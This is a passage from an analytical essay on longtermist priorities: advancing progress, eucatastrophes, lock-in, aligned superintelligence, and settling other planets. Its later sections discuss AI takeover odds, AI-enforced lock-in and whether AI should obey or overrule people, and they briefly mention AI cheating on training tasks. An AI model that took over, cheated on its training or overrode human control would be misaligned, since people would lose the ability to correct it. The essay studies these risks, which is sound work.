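An advancement of one year skips a year at today's level. If humanity's end has a fixed date, such as the arrival of a large asteroid, people get an extra year at the final level in return. But if the end comes from a technology that destroys humanity soon after its discovery, the discovery also comes a year early, so people lose the skipped year and gain none at the end. In his June 2024 essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, which brings the best songs sooner but leaves you with one fewer song.

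A speed-up with a movable end date is much worse, because people spend less time at every level, including the best ones.

Ord says he isn't arguing against progress, but he objects that historians and economists have shown how much it improved people's lives without asking whether it also shortens humanity's future. He thinks they missed the problem partly because economic models usually assume the future goes on forever, so there is always more of it to bring forward.

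Nobody knows which kind of end to expect, but an advancement can be worth having even if a fixed date is unlikely. If p is the chance of a fixed date, the expected gain per year of advancement is p × vₑ − v₀. As Ord notes, if the final years are ten times as good as present ones, p only has to exceed 10%. He doesn't mention that the same reasoning gives a much stricter condition for speed-ups, which is that p must exceed v̄/vₑ, or 80% in the example. If humanity spends most of its future close to its final level, a permanent speed-up gains little when the date is fixed and loses a lot when it brings the end forward.

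Progress can also affect risk in a third way. Some dangers recur each year that humanity remains vulnerable, so skipping a year avoids that year's risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each year with today's nuclear arsenals carries a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe, and that an advancement removes one such year. In the example, avoiding that risk adds about 8,000, nearly 900 times the 9 gained by reaching better years sooner.

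But advocates of progress can't assume that it lowers risk. Ord puts natural extinction risk below one in a thousand per century, which leaves little natural risk for new technology to remove, while technology seems to have created larger dangers. He sees more promise in advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others, such as defensive technology, moral progress or better institutions. If advancing everything together would be bad but advancing some parts would be good, then advancing only the remaining parts must be worse than advancing everything, and there may be a case for delaying them.

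### Changes as large as a eucatastrophe

Ord's formulas are for small changes, and he leaves large ones for later work. A eucatastrophe is a large change by definition, though one project can usually make it only slightly more likely. Simple arithmetic can extend his model to this case, but the extension is an illustration and not part of his chapter.

Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the near-term dangers, and the future is worth 100 if it does, so the expected value is 80. Suppose also that some event, which currently has almost no chance of happening, would permanently multiply the value of the future if humanity survives.

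- One more percentage point of survival raises expected value to 81, an increase of 1.25%.
- One more percentage point of chance, given survival, of an event that doubles the future raises expected value to 80.8, an increase of 1%.
- The same point for an event that makes the future ten times as good raises expected value to 87.2, an increase of 9%.

If the chance of survival is 80%, raising it by one percentage point is worth more than adding a point to the chance of an event that doubles the future's value. But adding a point to the chance of a tenfold gain is worth about seven times as much as a point of survival. The two kinds of work are equally valuable per point when the event multiplies value by 2.25. In general, the break-even multiple is 1 + 1/S, where S is the chance of survival. It rises to 3 if S is 50% and to 6 if S is 20%, so a gain has to be larger to match survival work when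 survival is less likely.

The result also depends on how likely the event already is, because expected value already includes that chance.

| Chance of the event already, given survival | One more point, doubling | One more point, tenfold | One more point of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 1% | 9% | 1.25% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 4.7% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 1.25% |

Suppose a tenfold gain in the value of the future already has an even chance of happening. Making that gain more likely is then worth only slightly more than making survival more likely, because saving humanity also preserves its chance of the gain.

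These comparisons use equal changes in percentage points, but a one-point change can take more effort in one case than in the other. Someone who could use the same resources to raise the chance of survival by eight points or the chance of a tenfold gain by one point should choose survival, even in the top row. The arithmetic also assumes that the gain wouldn't have happened anyway and that it lasts for the whole future, and either assumption could easily be wrong.

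### Would it have happened anyway?

Suppose the tenfold event would have happened a thousand years later without anyone's help. Bringing it about now would then improve only the first thousand years of a million-year future, which makes it an advancement rather than a eucatastrophe. An extra percentage point of chance would raise the future's expected value by about 0.0009% instead of 9%.

We may not know whether the event would have come later anyway. If there is a 90% chance it would have, an extra point of probability is worth about 0.1%, ignoring the delay. That is far less than a point of survival is worth, even though the event itself is just as good as before.

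Ord thinks this problem affects many proposed speed-ups, gains and enhancements. Agriculture probably sped up history, but people invented it independently in at least five parts of the world, so any one group of early farmers probably only made it arrive sooner. Scholars disagree about whether the industrial revolution would eventually have happened if it hadn't started as it did. Ord's best example of a contingent speed-up is the phonetic alphabet, which people invented only once.

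Preventing an existential catastrophe passes this test more easily, because the loss is permanent by definition. But extinction's effects on the rest of the universe aren't always permanent. MacAskill thinks another species on Earth would more likely than not rebuild civilisation. Even if none did, he gives aliens about a 50% chance of settling our part of the universe (Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, 2025). If the replacements are as good as we are, preventing human extinction is worth perhaps 75% less than it seems. In the example, an extra percentage point of survival probability would then add about 0.3% instead of 1.25%.

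These probabilities are guesses, and the discount assumes that other civilisations would do about as well as ours. Someone who thinks that human values are unusually good would apply a smaller discount. But a comparison of the two kinds of work that asks whether someone else would have brought about a gain should also ask whether someone else would have taken humanity's place if it were lost.

### The view that everything else washes out

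Even a gain that nobody else would have brought about might not last. If it has a 1% chance of being undone each century, it lasts 10,000 years on average, or 1% of a million-year future. The tenfold event's 9% then shrinks to 0.09%.

History gives some reason to expect this. Empires, religions and moral codes have replaced one another throughout recorded history, and few decisions from 5,000 years ago have clear effects that anyone could have predicted. Some people conclude that all effects eventually fade except those of extinction. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney discuss a related divide between a minimal view, on which the case for working on the far future may rest on a few dangers, and an expansive view, on which there are many ways to improve the far future and they matter in nearly every choice. They don't reach a firm conclusion about which view is right.

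The claim that only extinction has lasting effects gives no reason to prevent an AI takeover, as MacAskill and Assadi point out in their Forethought paper on maxipok. Many of the claim's supporters wouldn't like this consequence. If AI disempowered or killed everyone and went on to build its own civilisation, the universe would still contain a civilisation from Earth. To call this a disaster, the sceptic has to predict that one civilisation would be worse than another over millions of years, and the sceptic thinks nobody can make that kind of prediction. The view supports preventing the extinction of all intelligent life descended from us or made by us, which is a much narrower aim than maxipok.

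A sceptic could reply that an AI civilisation might differ from ours far more than any two human societies differ, so we can judge the large difference but not the small ones. That seems reasonable, and MacAskill allows that it may be true. But a sceptic who says this gives up the claim that extinction is unique. The disagreement is then over which differences are large enough to predict, and an event that makes the future ten times as good would also make a large difference.

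The way populations grow also matters. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, conclude that it is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models, because in some of these models losses short of extinction are permanent. A plague that kills half of humanity has no lasting effect on numbers if the population always returns to what the land can feed. But if the population keeps growing at the same rate from whatever size it has, every later generation is half as large as it would have been.

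### How a gain could last

MacAskill's main reply in Forethought's essay is that past change doesn't guarantee future change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but then settles in one slot. Societies have kept changing because rulers die, children don't share their parents' values, inventions upset old arrangements and rivals invade. He thinks advanced technology could remove each of these causes, making lock-in possible.

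The first way this could happen is through institutions that AI enforces. A world government, or a single dominant country, that wanted to make a constitution permanent could train an AI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it. It could then give this AI control over the police and the army, or build military and police robots that obey the constitution and prevent anyone from building others that don't. It would store copies of the AI in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. As the working copies learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to settling arguments about the US constitution by asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, instead of having judges interpret what they wrote.

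This doesn't require a single power to rule the world. Two countries could sign a treaty and build all their military AI to obey it, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to know how those systems would behave.

Values could also last without an enforcer. Leaders who don't age, or digital copies of them, could stay in power for as long as they liked. People who design their successors, whether biological or digital, could choose what those successors want. A dictator with this power wouldn't need to spy on anyone, because the citizens would sincerely support the regime. People might also edit their own minds so that no evidence could change their religion or politics.

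The first division of space resources could also have lasting effects. A group that holds a star system may be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker, because it is hard to hit a target from light years away. Defenders could also put up clouds of dust, or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants. If defence is this much easier than attack, whoever receives a star system first can keep it. Under a "finders keepers" rule, the most powerful groups at the time would hold most of the universe from then on, while under an auction the richest would. People could still trade or give away what they had, but the final distribution would depend heavily on the first one.

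Lock-in could begin before any of this technology exists. A government that can hold power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In his most hopeful example, the founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted for over two centuries. If the country went on to lead in superintelligence and built those values into institutions that AI enforces, the founders would have influenced the very distant future in a direction they wanted.

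MacAskill expects this century to remove about a third of the uncertainty about how good the future will be, mostly through events other than human extinction or AI takeover. In their later paper, he and Assadi judge lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction. Neither estimate comes from a model, and lock-in through AI rests on the strong assumption that AI can keep exactly the goal its makers gave it through ages of learning and copying. If nobody can build such AI, an attempt at lock-in might instead lock in a goal that no one chose.

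But the argument holds even if lock-in is unlikely. In the running example, suppose the tenfold event has some chance of becoming permanent and otherwise lasts 10,000 years on average. An extra percentage point of probability for the event is worth more than an extra point for survival if the chance of permanence is above about 13%. For an event that only doubles the future, even certain permanence isn't enough, since the extra point is worth at most 1%.

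Lock-in also makes mistakes permanent. The same enforcement system could protect a free society or a cruel one, so anyone seeking a lasting gain must know which changes would be good as well as which would last. MacAskill's conditions include this requirement. An effect must be one that could easily have gone otherwise, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life, and change the expected value of the future in a predictable direction. The third condition is the hardest to meet, because someone can be fairly sure that a decision about star systems will last and still have no idea which decision would be best.

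### Which world gets saved?

So far, the example has treated every surviving future as equally good. But a world that needs saving is probably badly run. In Trammell and MacAskill's example of a well-run and a badly run world, accounting for this cuts the value of preventing a catastrophe to about a fifth.

Expected value in their example is about 9.6% of the best feasible future, nearly all of it from the well-run world. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point in the more dangerous world adds only about 0.02 percentage points to this, an increase of 0.2%. Raising the chance of permanently doubling the future's value in both kinds of world by one percentage point would increase expected value by 1%. That is about five times as much as the gain from survival, whereas in the simpler example the doubling was worth less.

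The discount depends on the danger. An asteroid is as likely to hit a well-run world as a badly run one, so if both are equally able to deflect it, the world saved is an average one. A nuclear war is more likely in a world where governments can't cooperate, and preventing one war doesn't make them better at cooperating. Work on asteroids should therefore keep most of its apparent value, while work that only stops a particular war should lose some.

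MacAskill and Trammell add that a world where someone has just prevented a catastrophe probably faces a high risk every year, so it is likely to end sooner. If the risk is 20% per century, a civilisation that has just been saved can expect only about four more full centuries, compared with about 99 if the risk is 1%. MacAskill and Trammell also think that saving such a world could even be bad on some moral views, since it may be more prone to threats and extreme suffering.

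They see no strong reason to apply a similar discount to work on flourishing, but there may be one. A world where people achieve an enormous improvement is probably well run, and a well-run world is more likely to have made the improvement later without help. The improvement therefore depends less on the original work, although the improved future is just as valuable.

### When a gain can compete

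Hastening an event that would happen anyway can hardly ever compete with reducing risk, unless the future is short or the earlier arrival also makes humanity safer. Doubling the future's value can compete only if survival is worth less than it first appears, either because another civilisation might replace ours or because the worlds that need saving are in a poor state. A tenfold gain can compete under a much wider range of assumptions. If the gain would last and a percentage point of survival is worth the full 1.25%, it can compete if there is at least a 62% chance that it would never happen without help. If a percentage point of survival is worth only 0.2%, an 18% chance is enough.

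These thresholds assume that a point of each takes the same effort to gain, and nobody has good estimates of the effort required. They still suggest looking for very large improvements that people could easily miss for good, at times when the result is about to become permanent. Such moments are also dangerous, since a choice that could lock in a wonderful future could usually lock in a terrible one. People who influence that choice may be able to reduce the risk of catastrophe and raise the chance of a lasting gain at the same time. In the original example, moving one percentage point of probability from catastrophe to the tenfold future raises expected value from 80 to 90, or 12.5%, which is more than a point of survival and a point of the tenfold gain would add separately.

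## Aligned superintelligence as a candidate

Companies are now spending more to bring about advanced AI than any other possible eucatastrophe on Greaves's list. The hope is that an aligned superintelligence could solve problems that people never have. In his 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence, Bostrom suggests that it could cure every disease, regrow the neurons that Alzheimer's patients have lost and return old people to youthful health. It could also tell governments the likely consequences of major decisions, help them avoid wars and counter new biological weapons.

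These benefits don't all matter equally to the long-term future. Like early automation, a cure that people would have found anyway adds little to the value of a million-year future. Making humanity permanently safer is worth far more. Suppose that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other dangers give each century a 10% chance of being humanity's last. Humanity would then last ten centuries on average. If an aligned superintelligence cut the risk to 0.1%, humanity would last a thousand centuries on average, and a future of the same quality would be worth a hundred times as much. Superintelligence could also design the machines needed to use the energy of other stars, whose systems contain nearly all the resources within reach.

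*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a philosophy chapter, doubts these promises, concluding that we have too little reason to think we are close to a superintelligence that could solve major human problems. It also criticises people who would worsen climate change now to build one. The doubt about closeness has less force today. In autumn 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The doubt about usefulness is harder to dismiss, because ignorance isn't the only reason problems last. Governments know that a nuclear war would be ruinous, for example, but they keep the weapons. Even a superintelligence's advice would help only if the people in charge listened and wanted roughly the right things.

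### Soares's ranking of futures

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that humanity needs superintelligence for a great future and will probably destroy itself by building it. He sorted futures into seven classes, from "strong utopia" to "strong dystopia", and gave rough odds for each if people build an aligned superintelligence, build a misaligned one, or never build one. He said he had no model behind the numbers and might change them after a few more minutes' thought.

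Soares thought that a future with fully aligned superintelligence would be orders of magnitude better than one without any. But he expected AI to produce a "valueless wasteland" by default, in which a machine turns everything within reach into something nobody cares about. He gave the worst class of future a probability below 0.5% in every case, because it would require something to actively oppose everything people value.

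His odds for a world that never builds superintelligence depended mostly on aliens. He gave a 50% chance that an alien species would eventually overpower humanity, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would do so, and a 20% chance that people would keep control of their part of the universe. He thought ordinary humans would probably do fairly well if nobody interfered, slowly working out much of what a superintelligence could have told them. He still considered that a huge tragedy compared with what they could have had.

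But Soares saw no plausible way for humanity to avoid building superintelligence forever. If he is right, the eucatastrophe would be superintelligence turning out to be aligned, rather than its arrival, because only its alignment is in doubt. Soares was pessimistic about alignment. If someone put the chance at 5%, and valued the future at 100 with aligned AI and 0 otherwise, success would raise expected value from 5 to 100. This twentyfold gain passes even the stricter test that Greaves mentions.

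One reader objected that the answer follows from the definitions. Soares's good case assumes that people have solved every problem in aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want, so asking how well it turns out is like asking how likely a good outcome is, given a machine that creates good outcomes. Someone replied that most people would indeed agree about the good case once they agreed on the definitions, but that there was still a real question about misaligned AI, which might miss what people want by a little or by a lot.

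The objection refutes any claim that Soares's odds show aligned superintelligence to be a eucatastrophe. His definition of "aligned" makes it almost true by definition that an aligned superintelligence would be one, and all the difficulty is in meeting that definition. In the ordinary, weaker sense, an aligned AI reliably pursues what its makers want, so the outcome depends on who they are and what they ask for.

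### How confidence shrinks the gain

Suppose the future is worth 100 with aligned superintelligence, 10 if nobody ever builds superintelligence and 0 if a misaligned AI takes over. Three people agree on these values but disagree about the probabilities.

| | Aligned | Takeover | Never built | Expected value now | If aligned AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 80% | 10% | 11 | 9.1 times as high |
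| Undecided | 45% | 45% | 10% | 46 | 2.2 times as high |
| Optimist | 85% | 5% | 10% | 86 | 1.16 times as high |

Aligned superintelligence would be an enormous eucatastrophe for a pessimist, who doesn't expect it. An optimist already expects roughly that outcome, so the large change in expected value would come from a takeover, which would destroy all of it. Anyone who thinks aligned superintelligence is more likely than not is in the optimist's position. The limit on likely eucatastrophes implies that they can't also say it would double expected value, unless they think the alternatives are worse than nothing, perhaps because a misaligned AI would create vast numbers of suffering minds.

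The people most afraid of AI often have stronger grounds for calling aligned superintelligence a eucatastrophe than the people most excited about AI. But the label gives the two groups no reason to choose different work, because shifting a percentage point of probability from AI takeover to success is worth the same to both.

The table also shows that most of the gain could come before anyone builds a superintelligence. If research and good policy led the pessimist to adopt the optimist's numbers, and those numbers were right, expected value would rise from 11 to 86. The superintelligence's arrival would then add only 14 more. In that case, the eucatastrophe would be whatever made alignment likely, perhaps a scientific discovery or an agreement between governments.

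### Forecasts of arrival and of control

Most forecasts are about when very capable AI will arrive. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its dates forward sharply. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Even the group member who had expected this soonest had previously given it only a 50% chance before 2029. The group changed its forecast because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The group now gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything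 before 2028.

Other researchers expect a slower transition. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for the automation of all work was 2040.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect advanced AI to transform society, but they think the speed of change will depend more on people and organisations than on what the AI can do. A superintelligence might design a drug in an afternoon, but hospitals might still take years to adopt it. On this view, the benefits and some of the dangers would arrive more gradually than the AI Futures Project expects, which would give institutions more time to adapt.

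These dates are forecasts only of when superintelligence will arrive, but the expected gain also depends on how likely it is to be aligned. Suppose there is a 50% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2028. The chance of an aligned one by then is 45% if nine in ten such systems would be aligned, and 5% if one in ten would be.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined the board of its foundation, has given estimates that bear more directly on control. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview on 16 November, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at roughly one in three if developers didn't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the same period nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if they went ahead at full speed. He puts the three-year risk close to 50% if the companies take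 no proactive steps, according to *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Subtracting these figures from 100% doesn't give the chance of aligned superintelligence. Most of the remaining 90% for the coming year consists of cases in which nobody builds a superintelligence by then. Dividing the 10% by the one in three also doesn't show how often superintelligence would lead to takeover, because the one in three is conditional on developers not slowing down, while the 10% includes the possibility that they do.

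Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Fixing the ways that AI cheats on its training tasks should help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AI systems will find the rest of the solution themselves. Several approaches together could do better than the best one alone, so the overall chance of success isn't necessarily below one half. But someone who believes it is could consistently call success a eucatastrophe.

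Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people once the AIs were far more numerous and intelligent, and about how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice. Good behaviour in today's systems is some evidence that training can produce it, but weaker evidence about how a system would behave once it no longer depends on anyone's approval.

### What alignment leaves undecided

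*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay published by Forethought, argues that people should prepare not only for the challenge of alignment but also for many other changes that an AI-driven burst of progress would bring. It rejects the view, held by many people who expect superintelligence, that humanity will have a wonderful future if alignment succeeds and lose its future if alignment fails.

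An AI that does what it is told will also obey bad people. If it obeys the head of one company or government, that person could use it to take power, and then keep that power by having AI enforce the arrangement. The result could be an existential catastrophe even though the engineers had solved the alignment problem.

Spreading control widely makes this much less likely but doesn't guarantee a good future. An AI that served everyone equally would do what people asked, including when their requests reflected prejudice or indifference to minds unlike their own. If MacAskill is right that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, a free and prosperous society with obedient AI could still miss most of the possible value. Someone who thinks a good life for everyone on Earth is most of what matters will be much less worried.

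Aligning one system doesn't align the next one. A careless group could build a dangerous AI a year after a careful group built a safe one. Criminals could also use an obedient model to help develop a weapon. Kapoor and colleagues see alignment as only one part of a wide set of defences, and think the most neglected part is resilience, society's ability to withstand things going wrong.

If alignment alone doesn't secure the best future, the main gain may come after it. Suppose superintelligence has a 60% chance of being aligned, and otherwise takes over and leaves a future worth 0. If it is aligned, there is a 20% chance of a future worth 100 and an 80% chance of a mediocre one worth 10, for an average of 28. Expected value now is 0.6 × 28 = 16.8. Aligning the AI raises it to 28, a gain of 67%, which is less than a doubling. If people then set a course for the best future, expected value rises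 from 28 to 100, which is a eucatastrophe by any of Greaves's standards. If they instead settle permanently for the mediocre future, even with an AI that still does what they ask, expected value falls by 64%.

Given these numbers, someone who already expects alignment to succeed should look for large gains in later decisions, such as who may give the AI orders and whether future generations can change its instructions.

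### Obedience or good values

One response to the danger of obedient AI is to build AI with good values of its own and let it overrule people. In November 2026 a public argument broke out over whether that would be a triumph or a defeat. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Their reasoning resembles the argument that once evidence shows self-driving cars are safer, people who insist on driving themselves endanger others for no good reason.

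Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" but would want to stay in charge of many other decisions, even if they made them less well than AI would. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

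Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, even if central control would be more efficient. Axios, which had published Mills's report, stood by it.

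Amodei's distinction is useful because a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go and can sell the car, whereas people ruled by an AI might have no way to replace it. But an AI that is given enough separate tasks can end up governing. If AI writes the budgets, runs the power grid and drafts the laws, voters may keep the right to decide without understanding what they are deciding. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a world in which nobody can understand finance, politics or science any longer, even though no machine has seized power.

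Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, says that much of the industry already expects AI to take over running companies and governments. In a Harvard lecture, which he adapted in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), he urged people to keep control of their institutions. The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) that he thinks the consensus exists because people share "the intuition that it is inevitable". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, met one person who fits Ball's description, an employee of a large AI company. He expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule over everyone. He didn't want this, but he thought it much better than everyone dying, which he feared most.

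His answer shows how far the verdict depends on the baseline. Suppose two people agree about what life under a kindly AI would be like, and value it at 30 and extinction at 0. The first thinks these are the only possible outcomes and gives AI rule a 30% chance, so the expected value of the future is 9. A handover to the AI would more than triple that, which would make it a eucatastrophe. The second expects people to stay in control, with a 90% chance of a future worth 80 and a 10% chance of extinction. That gives an expected value of 72, and the same handover would destroy 58% of it.

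The choice between obedience and independent values also depends on what happens after a mistake. Suppose an AI with its own values has a 60% chance of having good ones, which lead to a future worth 80, and that the future is otherwise worth 5. The future's expected value is then 50. If the AI also accepts correction, and people notice and fix bad values half the time, the expected value rises to 65. But an AI that accepts correction may also accept orders from a tyrant. If a small group captures it with probability c, and the future is then worth 5, the expected value is 65 − 60c. The correctable AI is better only if the chance of capture is below 25%.

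Nobody knows the real probabilities, but this is a good reason not to treat obedience as safe in itself. Obedience is safest when many people share the power to give orders and the AI refuses to help anyone take that power from the rest, which requires the AI to have some values of its own. One reason to begin with more obedience than would be ideal in the end is that people can give a trustworthy AI more freedom later, but may be unable to take freedom back from an untrustworthy one. Soares allowed for something similar in 2022, suggesting that an aligned AI might set up some guardrails and then leave many of the choices about the future to people.

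### An event without a date

Greaves treats eucatastrophes as events, and it isn't clear that the arrival of aligned superintelligence would be a single event. Bostrom's calculations use a single launch date, but he says in a note that there may be no such moment, only a long series of advances and deployments as AI becomes part of the economy. He thinks the same considerations apply in that messier case.

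Most of the arithmetic carries over, but the label becomes harder to apply. Suppose expected value rises ninefold, from 10 to 90, as people spend five years making AI both more capable and more trustworthy. At a steady rate, it grows by about 3.7% a month, which is far short of doubling, so someone who checked each month for a eucatastrophe would never find one. Treating the five years as one event, as historians treat the industrial revolution, solves the problem, but people can usually draw such a boundary only afterwards.

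Soares's plan had two stages. The first was to align an early system well enough to do one limited job, stopping dangerous AI from spreading. The second was to use the extra time to learn, however long that took, how to aim AI at anything people might want. If the plan worked, much of the rise in expected value could come at the first stage, even though that system would not itself create art or cure disease.

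A system may also be aligned long before anyone can confirm it. A company might train a system with good values and find convincing evidence of them only two years later. On Greaves's preferred method, the training would be the eucatastrophe, and the evidence would only be good news about it. People would still have strong reasons to look for that evidence, since without it they might switch off a safe system or trust a dangerous one.

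### The price of waiting

Delaying superintelligence may be worthwhile if the danger falls as researchers learn more. Bostrom's paper examines what people alive now would lose from a delay. About 62 million people die each year, and a successful superintelligence might save some of them.

In his simplest comparison, a gamble on superintelligence lengthens lives on average even at a 97% risk of death, but this assumes that success would bring lives of 1,400 years. He also considers a case in which success adds only 20 years to the 40 that people can now expect. The gamble is then worthwhile only if the risk is below a third, or below two thirds if the longer lives are also twice as good. People who doubt that AI will stop ageing should therefore accept a much lower risk.

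Bostrom then lets the risk fall over time. When it starts low, launching at once is usually best. When it starts high, the best delay is longer, but usually less than ten years. The best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate to slow pace. If safety improves very fast, a short delay is enough, and if it hardly improves at all, waiting achieves little while people go on dying. If the risk is extremely high and safety does not improve, never launching is best in the model. Giving less weight to distant years lengthens the best delay, unless life after superintelligence would be so much better that it shortens the delay instead.

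Counting future generations makes it worthwhile to delay superintelligence for a much smaller gain in safety. Suppose superintelligence launched today has a 20% chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives people 1,400 years each, and that without it each person has a 2.5% chance of dying in the next year. Launching now gives people alive today 1,120 years on average. For them, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI to about 18%, an improvement of about two percentage points. For someone who counts everyone who could ever live, a year's deaths are a tiny part of the total, and the main drawback of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk from AI falls below 19.92%, an improvement of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

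Bostrom's paper covers only the interests of existing people, so it is a poor guide for someone concerned with the expected value of the whole future. In the version he posted online, Bostrom says he had planned an analysis aimed at reducing existential risk but left it for work that "might never get done".

The people who decide may not share that concern. An earlier analysis, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who wanted to survive would accept an even higher one. It concluded that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk. For example, a technique that cuts the risk from 60% to 30% could persuade someone to launch a system they otherwise wouldn't have.

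Bostrom and Christiano also disagree about when to pause. For many of the cases he models, Bostrom favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers have the real system to work with. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms now, because they can't protect what they discover. If they move quickly and pause at the end, someone could steal the models or methods and continue without them. He thinks better security would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve. His argument is a serious problem for Bostrom's late pause, which works only if the company that stops can prevent others from getting its system, but it is less of a problem if the security work is finished before the pause begins.

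On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a different kind of restraint in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. The suggested measure is perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

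*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the proposal's warning that even with perfect alignment, something vastly beyond our understanding "may also be beyond our control". Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Taken literally, this ranks even a happy life under a benevolent AI below a world that never has superintelligence. Soares would probably reverse that order, at least for an AI that truly pursued what people would ideally want. But people may be unable to tell such an AI from one that only appears to do so, and control lets them recover if they guess wrong.

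Limits that can be loosened later would take very little from the long-term future, since even a fifty-year delay is a tiny part of a million years, but permanent limits could leave humanity in the comfortable stagnation that Bostrom counts as a catastrophe. The more immediate problem is that the proposal doesn't specify a first limit, who would check that companies respect it, or a penalty for breaking it. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and that careful companies need shared rules so that they don't fall behind. The same fear of falling behind will tempt a company to ignore the limits first if it expects its rivals to ignore them.

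## Settling other planets as a candidate

People give two main reasons for settling other planets. The first is insurance, since people living elsewhere could carry on if something killed everyone on Earth. The second is expansion, since humanity's future could be far larger and longer if people spread to many planets. A single city on Mars might provide the insurance without leading to any expansion, so the two arguments should be assessed separately.

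### A model with two planets

Suppose humanity lives on one planet and has a 1% chance of going extinct each century. It then survives for 100 centuries on average. Now suppose it also settles a second planet, whose people can live without help from the first. Some dangers are local to one planet, while others are common to both. If one planet loses its people, people from the other resettle it within a century. Humanity then dies out only if a common danger strikes, or if local disasters empty both planets in the same century. This model and its numbers are an illustration, not an estimate from the literature.

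If 0.9 percentage points of the risk are local and 0.1 are common, the second planet cuts the risk per century from 1% to 0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%), or about 0.108%. Expected survival rises to about 925 centuries. If every century is worth the same, the future becomes more than nine times as valuable, which is clearly a eucatastrophe. If instead 0.1 points are local and 0.9 are common, expected survival rises only to about 111 centuries, a gain of 11%.

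| Local risk per century | Common risk per century | One planet | Two planets | Three planets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 points | 0.1 points | 100 centuries | 925 | 999 |
| 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 100 centuries | 199 | 200 |
| 0.1 points | 0.9 points | 100 centuries | 111 | 111 |

A second planet doubles expected survival only if slightly more than half of the risk is local. A third planet adds little, because most of the remaining risk is common. Reducing common risk therefore becomes more valuable once a second planet exists. For the risks in the top row, halving the common risk adds about 5 centuries to expected survival with one planet and nearly 800 with two.

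The result depends heavily on resettlement. If survivors can stay alive but can never return to the lost planet, expected survival falls from 925 centuries to about 147, because the first local disaster leaves humanity on one planet for good. A fragile settlement reduces expected survival less. Even if the settlement had a 10% chance of dying out each century, expected survival would be about 526 centuries, as long as people on Earth could always replace it.

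The gain from founding the settlement also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose people have a 50% chance of founding it and otherwise never will. Expected survival is then already a little over 500 centuries, and founding the settlement raises it by 80%, less than a doubling. If they would have founded it a century later anyway, doing so now adds only about 1%.

### Which dangers would reach both planets?

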